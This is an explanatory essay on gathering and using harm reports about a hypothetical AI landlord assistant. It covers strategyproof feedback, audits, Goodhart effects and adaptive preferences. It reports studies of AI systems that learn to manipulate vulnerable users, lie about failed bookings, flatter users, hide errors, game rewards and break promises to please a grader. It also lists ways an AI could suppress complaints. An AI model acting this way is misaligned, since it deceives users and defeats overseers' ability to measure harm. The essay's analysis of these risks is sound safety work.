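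Later figures from elsewhere in Canada fit both interpretations. *Whiplash claims and costs in British Columbia* (2002) suggested that the province, which still allowed people to sue for pain and suffering, had the highest rate of whiplash claims in the world, though such rates are difficult to compare. The prospect of more money could have encouraged more exaggeration, prompted more claims for minor injuries, or made disputes longer and more harmful.

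Northgate should therefore be slow to treat a fall in complaints as proof that the earlier ones were false. If it stopped compensating tenants for damp, complaints would probably fall even if every flat were as damp as before. Northgate can still decide claims quickly without first settling whether the earlier complaints were false. Quick decisions give people less time to build up an exaggerated case and spare honest people months of having to prove that they are suffering.

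### What people say they would pay

People can also overstate without any motive to deceive. Hypothetical bias is the tendency to give a higher value when the question is hypothetical than when real money is at stake. In 2005, the economist James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared the two. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, though a few studies found far larger gaps.

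The bias matters for contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something with no market price. The method became controversial after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the state, estimated the loss to Americans who might never visit the coast by asking households whether they would vote for a programme to prevent another such spill if it cost them a one-off tax. The median household would pay about 31 dollars, which implied a national loss of 2.8 billion dollars.

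Exxon funded research challenging the method. In one study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Critics concluded that people were expressing support for a good cause rather than valuing the birds. Defenders replied that the questionnaire had described even 200,000 birds as only about 2% of the population, so the three versions might have seemed similar.

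In 1993, a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the American government that such surveys could serve as a starting point for damages in court if they met strict conditions, such as asking people to vote yes or no at a stated cost and reminding them what else they could do with the money. The method remained disputed, and in 2012 the economist Jerry Hausman, a long-standing critic, called it hopeless.

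This history is a reason not to ask Joel what a dry cellar would be worth to him. A receipt for the boiler he lost is better evidence. The usual cure for hypothetical bias is to convince people that their answers will have consequences, but this also gives them a reason to exaggerate. A yes-or-no vote at a real cost reduces both hypothetical bias and exaggeration.

A more basic problem is that some answers may not express any view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an opinion when asked for one. Removing the least consistent annotators from RLHF data changed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the removed annotators were wrong. The problem should be smaller for Joel, because he is describing his own cellar rather than rating a stranger's text.

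### False reports in training

A developer who trains LeaseDesk on people's reports gives them a new reason to lie, because a false report can change how the system treats everybody. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. A rule is strategyproof if nobody gains by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. The paper finds that existing RLHF methods for balancing several people's preferences are not strategyproof.

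One example in the paper has two labelers, the people who give the feedback, and two possible policies. Suppose the labelers are Tomas and Irene, and the policies are two versions of LeaseDesk. Version A scores 1/2 for fast repairs and 1/2 for clear messages. Version B scores 3/4 for fast repairs and 0 for clear messages. Tomas cares only about speed, while Irene gives each quality a weight of 1/2. A version's return for each person is how good it is for them, given these weights.

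| | Return from version A | Return from version B |
|---|---|---|
| Irene | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Tomas, honestly | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Tomas, according to his false report | 0 | 3/4 |

The training method, MaxMin-RLHF, chooses the version that is best for whoever does worst under it. With honest reports it chooses A, since the lower return is 1/2 under A and only 3/8 under B. If Tomas instead answers as if he disliked clear messages as much as he likes fast repairs, his apparent return from A falls to 0, so the method switches to B. His true return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Irene's falls to 3/8.

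The lie makes Irene worse off, yet it raises their combined return from 1 to 9/8. A rule that maximised the total would also be vulnerable to lying. If Irene cared only about clear messages, this rule would choose A, but the same lie would switch it to B and reduce the total from 1 to 3/4. In a more extreme example, a single dishonest labeler makes a method of this kind perform almost arbitrarily badly.

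Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, when there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof voting rule that doesn't involve chance is a dictatorship, in which one person always gets their favourite.

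Letting a dictator choose for everyone can lose most of the available value. Suppose ten tenants each have a different favourite version of LeaseDesk, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise produces a total value of 9.9, while any one tenant's favourite produces about 1. Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help, because every tenant's favourite has the same low total.

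The researchers avoid this result by adding assumptions. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. It estimates from each person's comparisons how much weight that person gives to each feature of the system's behaviour.
2. It surrounds each estimate with a range of plausible values, because the data are noisy.
3. It takes the median weight for each feature, which produces a range of plausible medians.
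4. It scores every policy by the least favourable of these medians.
5. It chooses the policy with the highest score.

The most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves this gain, provided they cover the system's possible behaviour well enough. With many labelers and many comparisons each, the chosen policy also approaches the best one.

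The guarantee's main assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently. Clear messages and fast repairs might meet this condition, but if Northgate has only three contractors, a faster repair for Joel means a slower one for somebody else. The guarantee also requires a lot of data from each person, and most people who report harm will do so only once.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much people can gain by lying, rather than ruling out any gain. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reduce each person's report to a vote on each decision the system faces. Nobody can gain by overstating the strength of a preference, because the rule ignores strength. They prove that such rules are strategyproof when a person's welfare is a weighted sum of known features.

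Rules that ignore the strength of people's preferences can sacrifice a small group with a great deal to lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the result can be arbitrarily bad under one such rule, random dictatorship. The loss was modest in their four real datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and imaginary traffic accidents. Large losses seem much more likely with harm reports. For example, a slightly quicker screening process may benefit 1,940 housing applicants a little, while the 60 it wrongly rejects lose their chance of a home.

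### Limiting what a report can do

Medians and caps can also limit the effect of exaggeration outside training. Suppose five tenants rate the noise from a lift at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, and the last tenant's honest rating would have been 6. The exaggeration raises the mean from 3.6 to 4.2, but the median is 3 either way. A cap that counts every rating above 6 as 6 keeps the mean at 3.6.

Now suppose the tenant reported 9 honestly, because her bedroom is next to the motor. The median doesn't reflect how badly she is affected, and the cap understates it by a third. A median therefore suits a shared choice on which people have different tastes, such as the volume of the lift's chime, but it is a poor way to find out who has been badly harmed.

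A complaint budget leaves more room for strong reports. Northgate could give each tenant ten points a year to divide among their problems. A tenant who gave eight to a dripping tap would have two left for a broken heater. In 2007, the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that rationing reports across many similar, unrelated decisions can make honesty nearly optimal. But the budget relies on everyone having about the same amount of trouble. A tenant with five serious problems must understate some of them, and Amira, who dealt with LeaseDesk once, could exaggerate her complaint without taking points from another.

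Making complaints harder to file is a cruder way to discourage exaggeration. Of the 61 complaints from rejected applicants in the earlier example, 18 were correct. Suppose a 20-dollar fee or a long form deters half of the people with unfounded complaints and a third of those with correct ones. Northgate would receive about 33 complaints, 12 of them correct. The share of correct complaints would rise only from 30% to 36%, and six more victims would not report their harm. Most of the unfounded complaints are probably honest mistakes, since applicants cannot see why LeaseDesk rejected them. A fee also deters poor people more than rich ones.

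### Checking reports

An audit can distinguish a false report from a true one, at least when the harm leaves evidence. Suppose a tenant gains G by exaggerating, Northgate checks a share q of reports, and anyone it catches gets nothing and pays a penalty F. Exaggeration doesn't pay if

F ≥ G × (1 − q) / q

If G is 100 dollars and Northgate checks one report in ten, the penalty must be at least 900 dollars. Checking half of the reports lowers the minimum penalty to 100 dollars.

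Auditors make mistakes, so honest people can be penalised. If an auditor wrongly rejects 5% of true reports and checks one in ten, one honest reporter in 200 will face the 900-dollar penalty. The average cost is only 4.50 dollars per report, but a tenant with no savings might sensibly stay silent. More frequent checks with smaller penalties are fairer. Northgate should penalise only deliberate falsehoods, and should not penalise reports of harms such as fear, which an auditor cannot measure.

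Reputation weights penalize inaccurate reporters with a loss of influence instead of a fine. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give everyone the same weight at first, then adjust the weights as the truth becomes known. In one of their applications, drivers report traffic jams and road sensors later show who was right. Hao and Duan prove that their rule makes honest reporting in each reporter's interest. The cumulative gap between the rule's combined answers and those of the most accurate reporter grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. With a median, the gap can grow at a steady rate, because the median never gives the most accurate reporter full weight.

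Northgate could use something similar for broken lifts, which many tenants report and a technician can inspect. It would do little for Amira, who has no record and may never file again. A tenant whose real problems are hard to verify could even lose influence for being honest.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) tests how reliable people are before trusting them, by showing them answers from two models, one of which is known to be better, and checking which they choose. This makes sense for ratings of text, but someone who judges chatbot answers poorly may still report a flood accurately.

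### Paying for the truth

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism makes people pay for the loss their reports impose on others. Suppose Joel and Irene both want a contractor's only free morning, which is worth $300 to Joel and $200 to Irene. Joel gets the morning and pays $200, which is what Irene loses by going without. Claiming $1,000 would not help him, since he would still pay $200. If Irene claimed $400, she would win but pay $300 for something worth $200 to her.

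This is an elegant way to allocate a scarce service, but it treats victims badly. Joel would have to pay because Northgate's own pipe flooded his cellar. How much people offer also depends on what they can afford, so a wealthy tenant with a dripping tap could outbid Irene. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that payments are often impractical.

Peer prediction pays the reporter instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends it, along with VCG, as a way to think about RLHF feedback when nobody can observe the truth directly. The simplest version pays two people when their answers match. In Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, people answer a question and also predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

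These methods can work when many people observe the same thing, such as a lift that stops every week, but they are much less suitable for unusual harms. If Irene has the only damp flat in the building, her honest report won't match anyone else's. Tenants could also collect the reward for matching answers by all agreeing that everything is fine. Dai and colleagues, who have begun to model payments for AIR systems, point out that payments may change who reports as well as what they say. The administrator must therefore allow for both when estimating the harm.

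Budgets, penalties, reputations and payments all require Northgate to know who is reporting, which is what frightened tenants want to avoid. An outside administrator could verify tenants' identities and pass on only the reports, though a report describing a particular flat may still identify the tenant. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that annotators become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. Hiding the method is no solution, however, because it would also prevent honest people from knowing what information matters.

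When tenants' reports serve as an evaluation target, Northgate can often correct for exaggeration without punishing or discounting anyone. Suppose tenants report a total of 1,000 days without heating. An inspector checks a random tenth of the reports against the boiler records and finds that the true number of days is 80% of the number claimed. Northgate can then estimate the total at 800 days. It would have to repeat the check every year, since tenants may exaggerate more once they learn what the figure is for. The correction also misses days that frightened tenants never reported, so Northgate would need to check some of their boilers too.

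## Training a model on harm reports

When Northgate uses harm reports only to judge LeaseDesk, it can try to correct for exaggeration and unreported harm. Correcting for these becomes much harder once LeaseDesk's developer trains the system to draw fewer reports. Suppose that nobody reports falsely and that training could lead to either of two policies (complete ways for LeaseDesk to behave).

| | Policy A | Policy B |
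|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10% | 15% |
| Share of harmed people who report | 20% | 5% |
| People who report | 2% | 0.75% |

Out of 10,000 people, B harms 500 more than A does but draws 125 fewer reports. If the developer subtracts a penalty for each report, training will favour B. Training would favour B even if 13% of the people B harmed reported the harm, because B would still draw slightly fewer reports than A.

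The same count can be a good way to judge LeaseDesk. If a developer changes the system for an unrelated reason and reports fall by half, the most likely explanation is often that it harms fewer people. But training searches through a huge number of small changes for any that lower the count, and making harmed people less likely to report lowers it just as well as harming fewer of them. Reducing reporting may also be easier, because LeaseDesk can't hire another contractor but does write every message that tenants receive. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target.

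### Fewer reports, same harm

LeaseDesk could lower the count without helping anyone in at least four ways:

- It could hide the harm, for example by marking Joel's repair as complete or by sending Amira a rejection that gives her no reason to suspect an error.
- It could delay the harm. If the developer scores each decision after 30 days, a complaint on day 40 costs LeaseDesk nothing.
- It could discourage complaints by asking for photographs and then for better photographs, or by being so friendly that complaining feels rude.
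- It could choose people who rarely complain. If 100 households have to wait for repairs, picking those who report 5% of the time instead of 20% cuts the expected number of reports from 20 to 5.

A system might also change what people want, so that they no longer mind.

LeaseDesk can do all of this without planning to. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a very simple simulated policy on a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. The actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but was not part of the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If LeaseDesk's friendlier messages happen to draw fewer complaints, training will make it friendlier, whether or not the repairs improve. A trait that never appears cannot spread this way, so a developer could look for such correlations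 before training.

### Why correcting for the reporting rate fails

Dividing the number of reports by a single reporting rate doesn't correct the comparison between policies, because dividing both counts by the same number can't change which is lower. Suppose Northgate surveyed tenants under policy A and found that 20% of those harmed had reported it. Its estimate for A would be 2% / 0.20 = 10%, which is right. Using the same rate for B, it would estimate 0.75% / 0.20 = 3.75%, when the true figure is 15%.

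Correcting each group's reports separately helps more. If harmed tenants report 20% of the time in one building and 5% of the time in another, Northgate could count each report from the first building as 5 cases of harm and each report from the second as 20. LeaseDesk would then gain nothing by moving late repairs to the building where tenants report less. But if LeaseDesk's messages lowered the reporting rate there from 5% to 2.5%, the estimated harm would halve with no change in the repairs. The methods for comparing groups have the same weakness, because training can change how much more readily one group reports than another.

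Northgate could instead measure the reporting rate again for every new policy. This would work, but to calculate the share of harmed people who report, Northgate would need to know how many people the policy harmed, perhaps by inspecting a random sample of flats. Northgate would then have a direct estimate of harm and would not need to train on reports.

### The founding experiment on feedback gaming

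Feedback gaming is a model's learned habit of earning good feedback by influencing the person who gives it. The founding experiment is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and repeated the following loop:

1. The model talks to simulated users, each with a written opening message and sometimes a personal background.
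2. Another language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as "thumbs up" and the bottom-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down". They don't train on the rest.
4. A training method called KTO, which needs only good and bad examples rather than pairs to compare, makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.
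5. The updated model goes back to step 1.

They did this in four environments, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total.

| Environment | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage it, in one case with tips on stealing medicine to sell |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
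| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the disadvantages |
| Political questions | Hints at a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking case is the closest to a harm report. Users couldn't see the error themselves and gave bad ratings when they heard about it, so the model got better ratings by hiding it.

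At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else ordinary advice. The gameable users' backgrounds described them as gullible. In another test, half of the users were gameable and differed from the others only in liking red rather than blue, but the model still learned to tell them apart. When the two kinds of user began with identical messages, the model had to distinguish them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

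Targeting is hard to detect with averages. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained models' scores did not differ from the original's. If LeaseDesk treated 2% of Northgate's 800 renewing households badly, only 16 households would have anything to report.

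The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. In the second, another language model removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often helped. In the booking environment, though, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned a kind of manipulation that is much harder to recognise. It raised doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

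The main limitation is that no real person took part. The simulated users followed the researchers' prompts, the booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who took the risky action always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Real people who are easy to influence probably give less consistent feedback than these simulations, so a real group of 2% might be too small for a model to learn from. The researchers saw similar behaviour in other models, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF with human evaluators can teach a model to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions.

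### What happened with real users

Meta has since trained a chatbot on reactions from its users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart emoji, which about 0.1% of replies get. They first used the model to evaluate ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to get hearts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave.

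They then made the prediction a training target, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live users.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. At the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real hearts had not revealed these problems, because it did not measure whether anyone was better off.

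Training a model to avoid complaints might work differently from training it to earn praise, such as a heart. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, offers some evidence. The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

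Training on user responses also had benefits. In Cursor's tests, users kept slightly more of Composer's edits and sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied messages. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. This is plausible for programmers, who can usually see whether their code runs, but much less so for Amira, who cannot see the record that LeaseDesk matched her to.

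Dishonest users are another risk. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback could make a model give false information to all its users.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

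Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but nobody flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' favourable response than to the testers' unease. Its user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that it had just added to the training.

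The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By these dates the episode lasted about five days, a little less than the week that Dai and colleagues' account suggests.

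In its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked everyone who had spoken up. OpenAI did not say in either post how much public complaints influenced the decision. They probably mattered a good deal, because the model had passed the company's own tests and the problem became clear only after release.

People's reactions therefore helped both to cause the fault and to expose it. The thumbs-up ratings came from people who had just enjoyed a flattering answer, while the public complaints were about the model's general behavior. Just as importantly, OpenAI had trained the model on the ratings but not on the complaints, so the complaints were still informative. If OpenAI had trained the model to reduce complaints on social media, the model might have ended up flattering people too subtly for anyone to complain.

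OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the sycophancy.

### Models that side with the grader

A model can game feedback without recognising that it is being scored. If it does recognise this, it could infer what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

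A reward-seeking model is difficult to distinguish from a well-meaning one, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task.

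The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), compares two stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. At the early stage, the model broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader favored finishing the task and 24% when it believed the grader favored honesty. At the late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. The later model was more honest when it believed the grader favored honesty, so it would have looked like an improvement in any test where it held that belief.

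These versions of o3 had not received safety training, so the percentages don't describe a product that people used. The tendency to side with the grader rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, but the evidence was mixed on some of them, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. The grader in the documents was automatic, and no study here shows a model reasoning about harm reports. Still, a reward-seeking LeaseDesk could learn that tenants have a feedback button and applicants don't, and be careful only with tenants.

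### Asking after the consequences

One proposed fix is to ask people for feedback later, when they know what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this hindsight feedback in *RLHS*. Someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict the outcome, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. For instance, a shop's chatbot can get a good rating by falsely claiming that a television has the 8K screen a customer needs, because the customer finds out only after buying it.

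Waiting for real consequences is slow and may expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences instead. A language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The simulated customer rates the chatbot only after the simulation shows whether the product meets the customer's needs. Errors in the simulation don't give the chatbot an incentive to lie, as long as the simulation's predictions don't depend on what the chatbot said.

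The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 real people. Half used one trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
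| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase counted as −1 if it lacked the feature the person needed, and buying nothing counted as 0. The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left people worse off on average than buying nothing would have.

This is strong evidence for asking later, at least about a simple purchase with one clear requirement. Northgate's decisions are more complicated. A simulation of Irene's bedroom would have to predict the damp a year after the repair, and someone would have to check that prediction. If Northgate waited for the real result, LeaseDesk might have changed several times by then. Asking on a fixed date would also reward LeaseDesk for harms that appear after it. Amira might know no more about the mistaken record after a year than on the day she was rejected.

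Developers are nevertheless moving in this direction. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as coding tasks get longer, because users will judge a finished result.

### Allowing for what people cannot see

Another repair is to account for hidden events directly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF when the person giving feedback sees only part of what the AI did. In one of its examples, an AI agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. If the user is too trusting, training teaches the agent to suppress them.

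"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that when ordinary RLHF settles on a policy that isn't the best one, the policy has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it makes people overestimate its results more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it makes people underestimate its results less than the best policy would, but gets worse results, just as an employee who spends the whole day writing reports about the work gets less of it done. The proof assumes that what people see depends only on what happened, without random noise.

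A damp wall shows how a developer might correct for this. Suppose a contractor can either cure the damp, which is worth 10 to the tenant, or paint over it, which has an unknown value x. Both leave a clean wall. Tenants who see a clean wall think there is a 90% chance that the contractor cured the damp, and they rate the repair 8 on average. Ordinary RLHF would give both kinds of repair a score of 8. A developer who knows what the tenants believe can instead write

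0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × x = 8

and work out that x is −10, so LeaseDesk should never order the paint.

The developer needs to know that a real cure is worth 10, which it might learn from tenants who watched the work. Otherwise it has one equation with two unknowns, and the ratings would fit a cure worth 10 and paint worth −10 as well as a value of 8 for both. Lang and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback cannot always resolve such ambiguity. When they built knowledge of the user's beliefs into training, the agent learned the best policy in three of four toy cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the feedback was still too ambiguous, and the agent continued to hide its errors.

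The method also requires an accurate model of what people believe, including what they believe about the AI itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a study that people's preferences changed with what they believed the system could do. If LeaseDesk made tenants more trusting, the 90% in the equation would be out of date.

The more recent *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bases the reward on an estimate of the hidden situation instead of only on what is visible. It proves a limit on how much errors in a learned model of the world can distort that estimate and, in turn, the reward. This is useful when a developer can model a system's surroundings reasonably well, but nobody has such a model of 1,000 flats and their tenants.

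### Keeping reports out of training

The simplest fix is to use reports only to evaluate a model. Han and colleagues recommend something similar for predicted hearts. They think these predictions can help developers decide whether to release a new version, if other tests cover helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

The effect of choosing between finished versions by their number of reports is easier to estimate than the effect of training on reports. Suppose the versions differ in how much harm they do and, independently, in how often harmed people report it. If harm and reporting rates vary by similar proportions, a version with a quarter of the average number of reports will typically do about half the average harm and have about half the average reporting rate. Choosing it reduces harm, but by less than the drop in reports. If reporting rates vary twice as much as harm (measured on a logarithmic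 scale), that version will typically do about 76% of the average harm. If the more harmful versions also make people less likely to report harm, as with policies A and B, choosing the version with the fewest reports could increase harm.

Leaving reports out of the reward also doesn't help much if a close substitute stays in. If the developer trains LeaseDesk on the "Was this helpful?" button, the system may learn to soothe people, which makes them file fewer reports. The GPT-4o update had this weakness, since user ratings influenced both the training and the decision to release it.

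Northgate's developer could instead base the reward on inspections of randomly chosen repairs, including some that LeaseDesk has marked as complete. LeaseDesk could not improve its score by discouraging complaints, because the inspector would come whether or not anyone had complained. If the inspections showed steady improvement while complaints kept rising, Northgate would know to look for something the inspector was missing.

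Reports can still improve the training indirectly. If Joel's complaint shows that LeaseDesk ignores damage to neighbouring houses, the developer can write a hundred test cases about leaks that cross a property line and train on those. Similarly, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. LeaseDesk cannot do better on a test case by persuading someone not to complain, but the developer will only think to write one if people like Joel keep reporting.

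## Adaptive preferences and people who no longer complain

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to limited options, so that they no longer complain about a bad condition. For example, Irene knows that her bedroom is damp, but she has stopped telling anyone. If she has formed an adaptive preference, she won't report the damp even if the complaint form is a good one.

### Why a tenant stops writing

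A tenant may fall silent for several reasons, and Northgate would need to respond differently to each.

| Reason | Does she still mind? | What might bring a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: she finds out that the stain is old and the wall is dry | No, with good reason | New damp |
| Deliberate change: she takes up meditation to worry less about the flat | Less, by choice | A change of mind |
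| Resignation: she expects nothing to happen | Yes | Proof that complaints work |
| Fear: she worries about her lease | Yes | Protection from retaliation |
| Adaptation: she has got used to it | Hardly | Perhaps only a winter in a dry room |

Northgate can test for some of these reasons for silence. If it repairs three neighbouring flats within a week of a complaint and Irene then writes in, she was probably resigned. If she stays silent, she may have adapted or may still be afraid. One person can also have several reasons at once.

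### Four accounts of adaptation

The best-known account of adaptive preferences is the philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. For Elster, this change happens unconsciously, because it is painful to want something out of reach. Irene fits his account if she finds dry bedrooms stuffy because she couldn't have one, and doesn't realise that this is the reason.

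Northgate could rarely confirm this, because a complaint form can't reveal an unconscious process. The account also seems to cover the wrong cases. It includes people who gave up a childhood dream of becoming a great opera singer. Most people with that dream do give it up, often without noticing, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out that this is often a good thing. The account would also miss Irene's grandson if he has never slept in a dry room, because he had no wish for one to give up, even though the damp is just as bad for him.

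The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with what adaptation does to measurement. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) recounts his example of widows and widowers in India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. The widows suffered more malnutrition, but only 2.5% of them described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. A government that allocated healthcare by complaint would have treated the men first. The figures don't prove that the widows had stopped minding, since some may have thought it improper to complain. Either way, their complaints were a poor measure of their health, which is why it helps that Northgate can measure the moisture in Irene's wall without knowing how she feels about it.

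Someone still has to decide what to measure. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) defends a list of central capabilities, which are opportunities that everyone needs for a good life. Bodily health is on the list, so Irene's contentment gives Northgate no reason to leave the damp untreated. Nussbaum doesn't think information alone is enough to correct a bad preference. She discusses educational videos that made Indian women more aware of their options, and argues that nobody would call the result progress if the videos had taught the women to hide in the house all day.

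Nussbaum's list is supposed to rest on wide agreement, but she discounts people who reject an item on it, which makes the argument circular. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* suggests a way to avoid this. People need to have had an opportunity before their rejection of it counts as evidence, but they don't need to value it. Irene's indifference to dry rooms would therefore count if she had formed it while living in one.

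The philosopher Serene Khader also measures preferences against a person's basic flourishing, but she warns against treating people with suspect preferences as irrational. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by Ingrid Robeyns, lists three mistakes Khader thinks outsiders make. They treat a lack of options as a psychological problem, they overlook trade-offs, and they fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Irene may be unable to afford another flat, or she may accept the damp because the rent is low and her grandson's nursery is nearby. Khader would want Northgate to talk to Irene before deciding that she has adapted.

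These accounts are easier to reconcile if we ask what the preference is meant to show. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests from those that are a poor guide to what others owe that person. A widow who gives her food to her children may be acting sensibly in her situation, but her acceptance of hunger doesn't justify giving her less healthcare. Similarly, it may be just as sensible for Irene to stop fighting a landlord who never comes, but Northgate would still owe her a dry room.

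It isn't clear how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of people born in Britain in 1970. Among 16-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to stay. This could be adaptation, but some of those who left may have needed to earn money. David Clark, who studies international development, found only limited support for the idea that adaptation is widespread.

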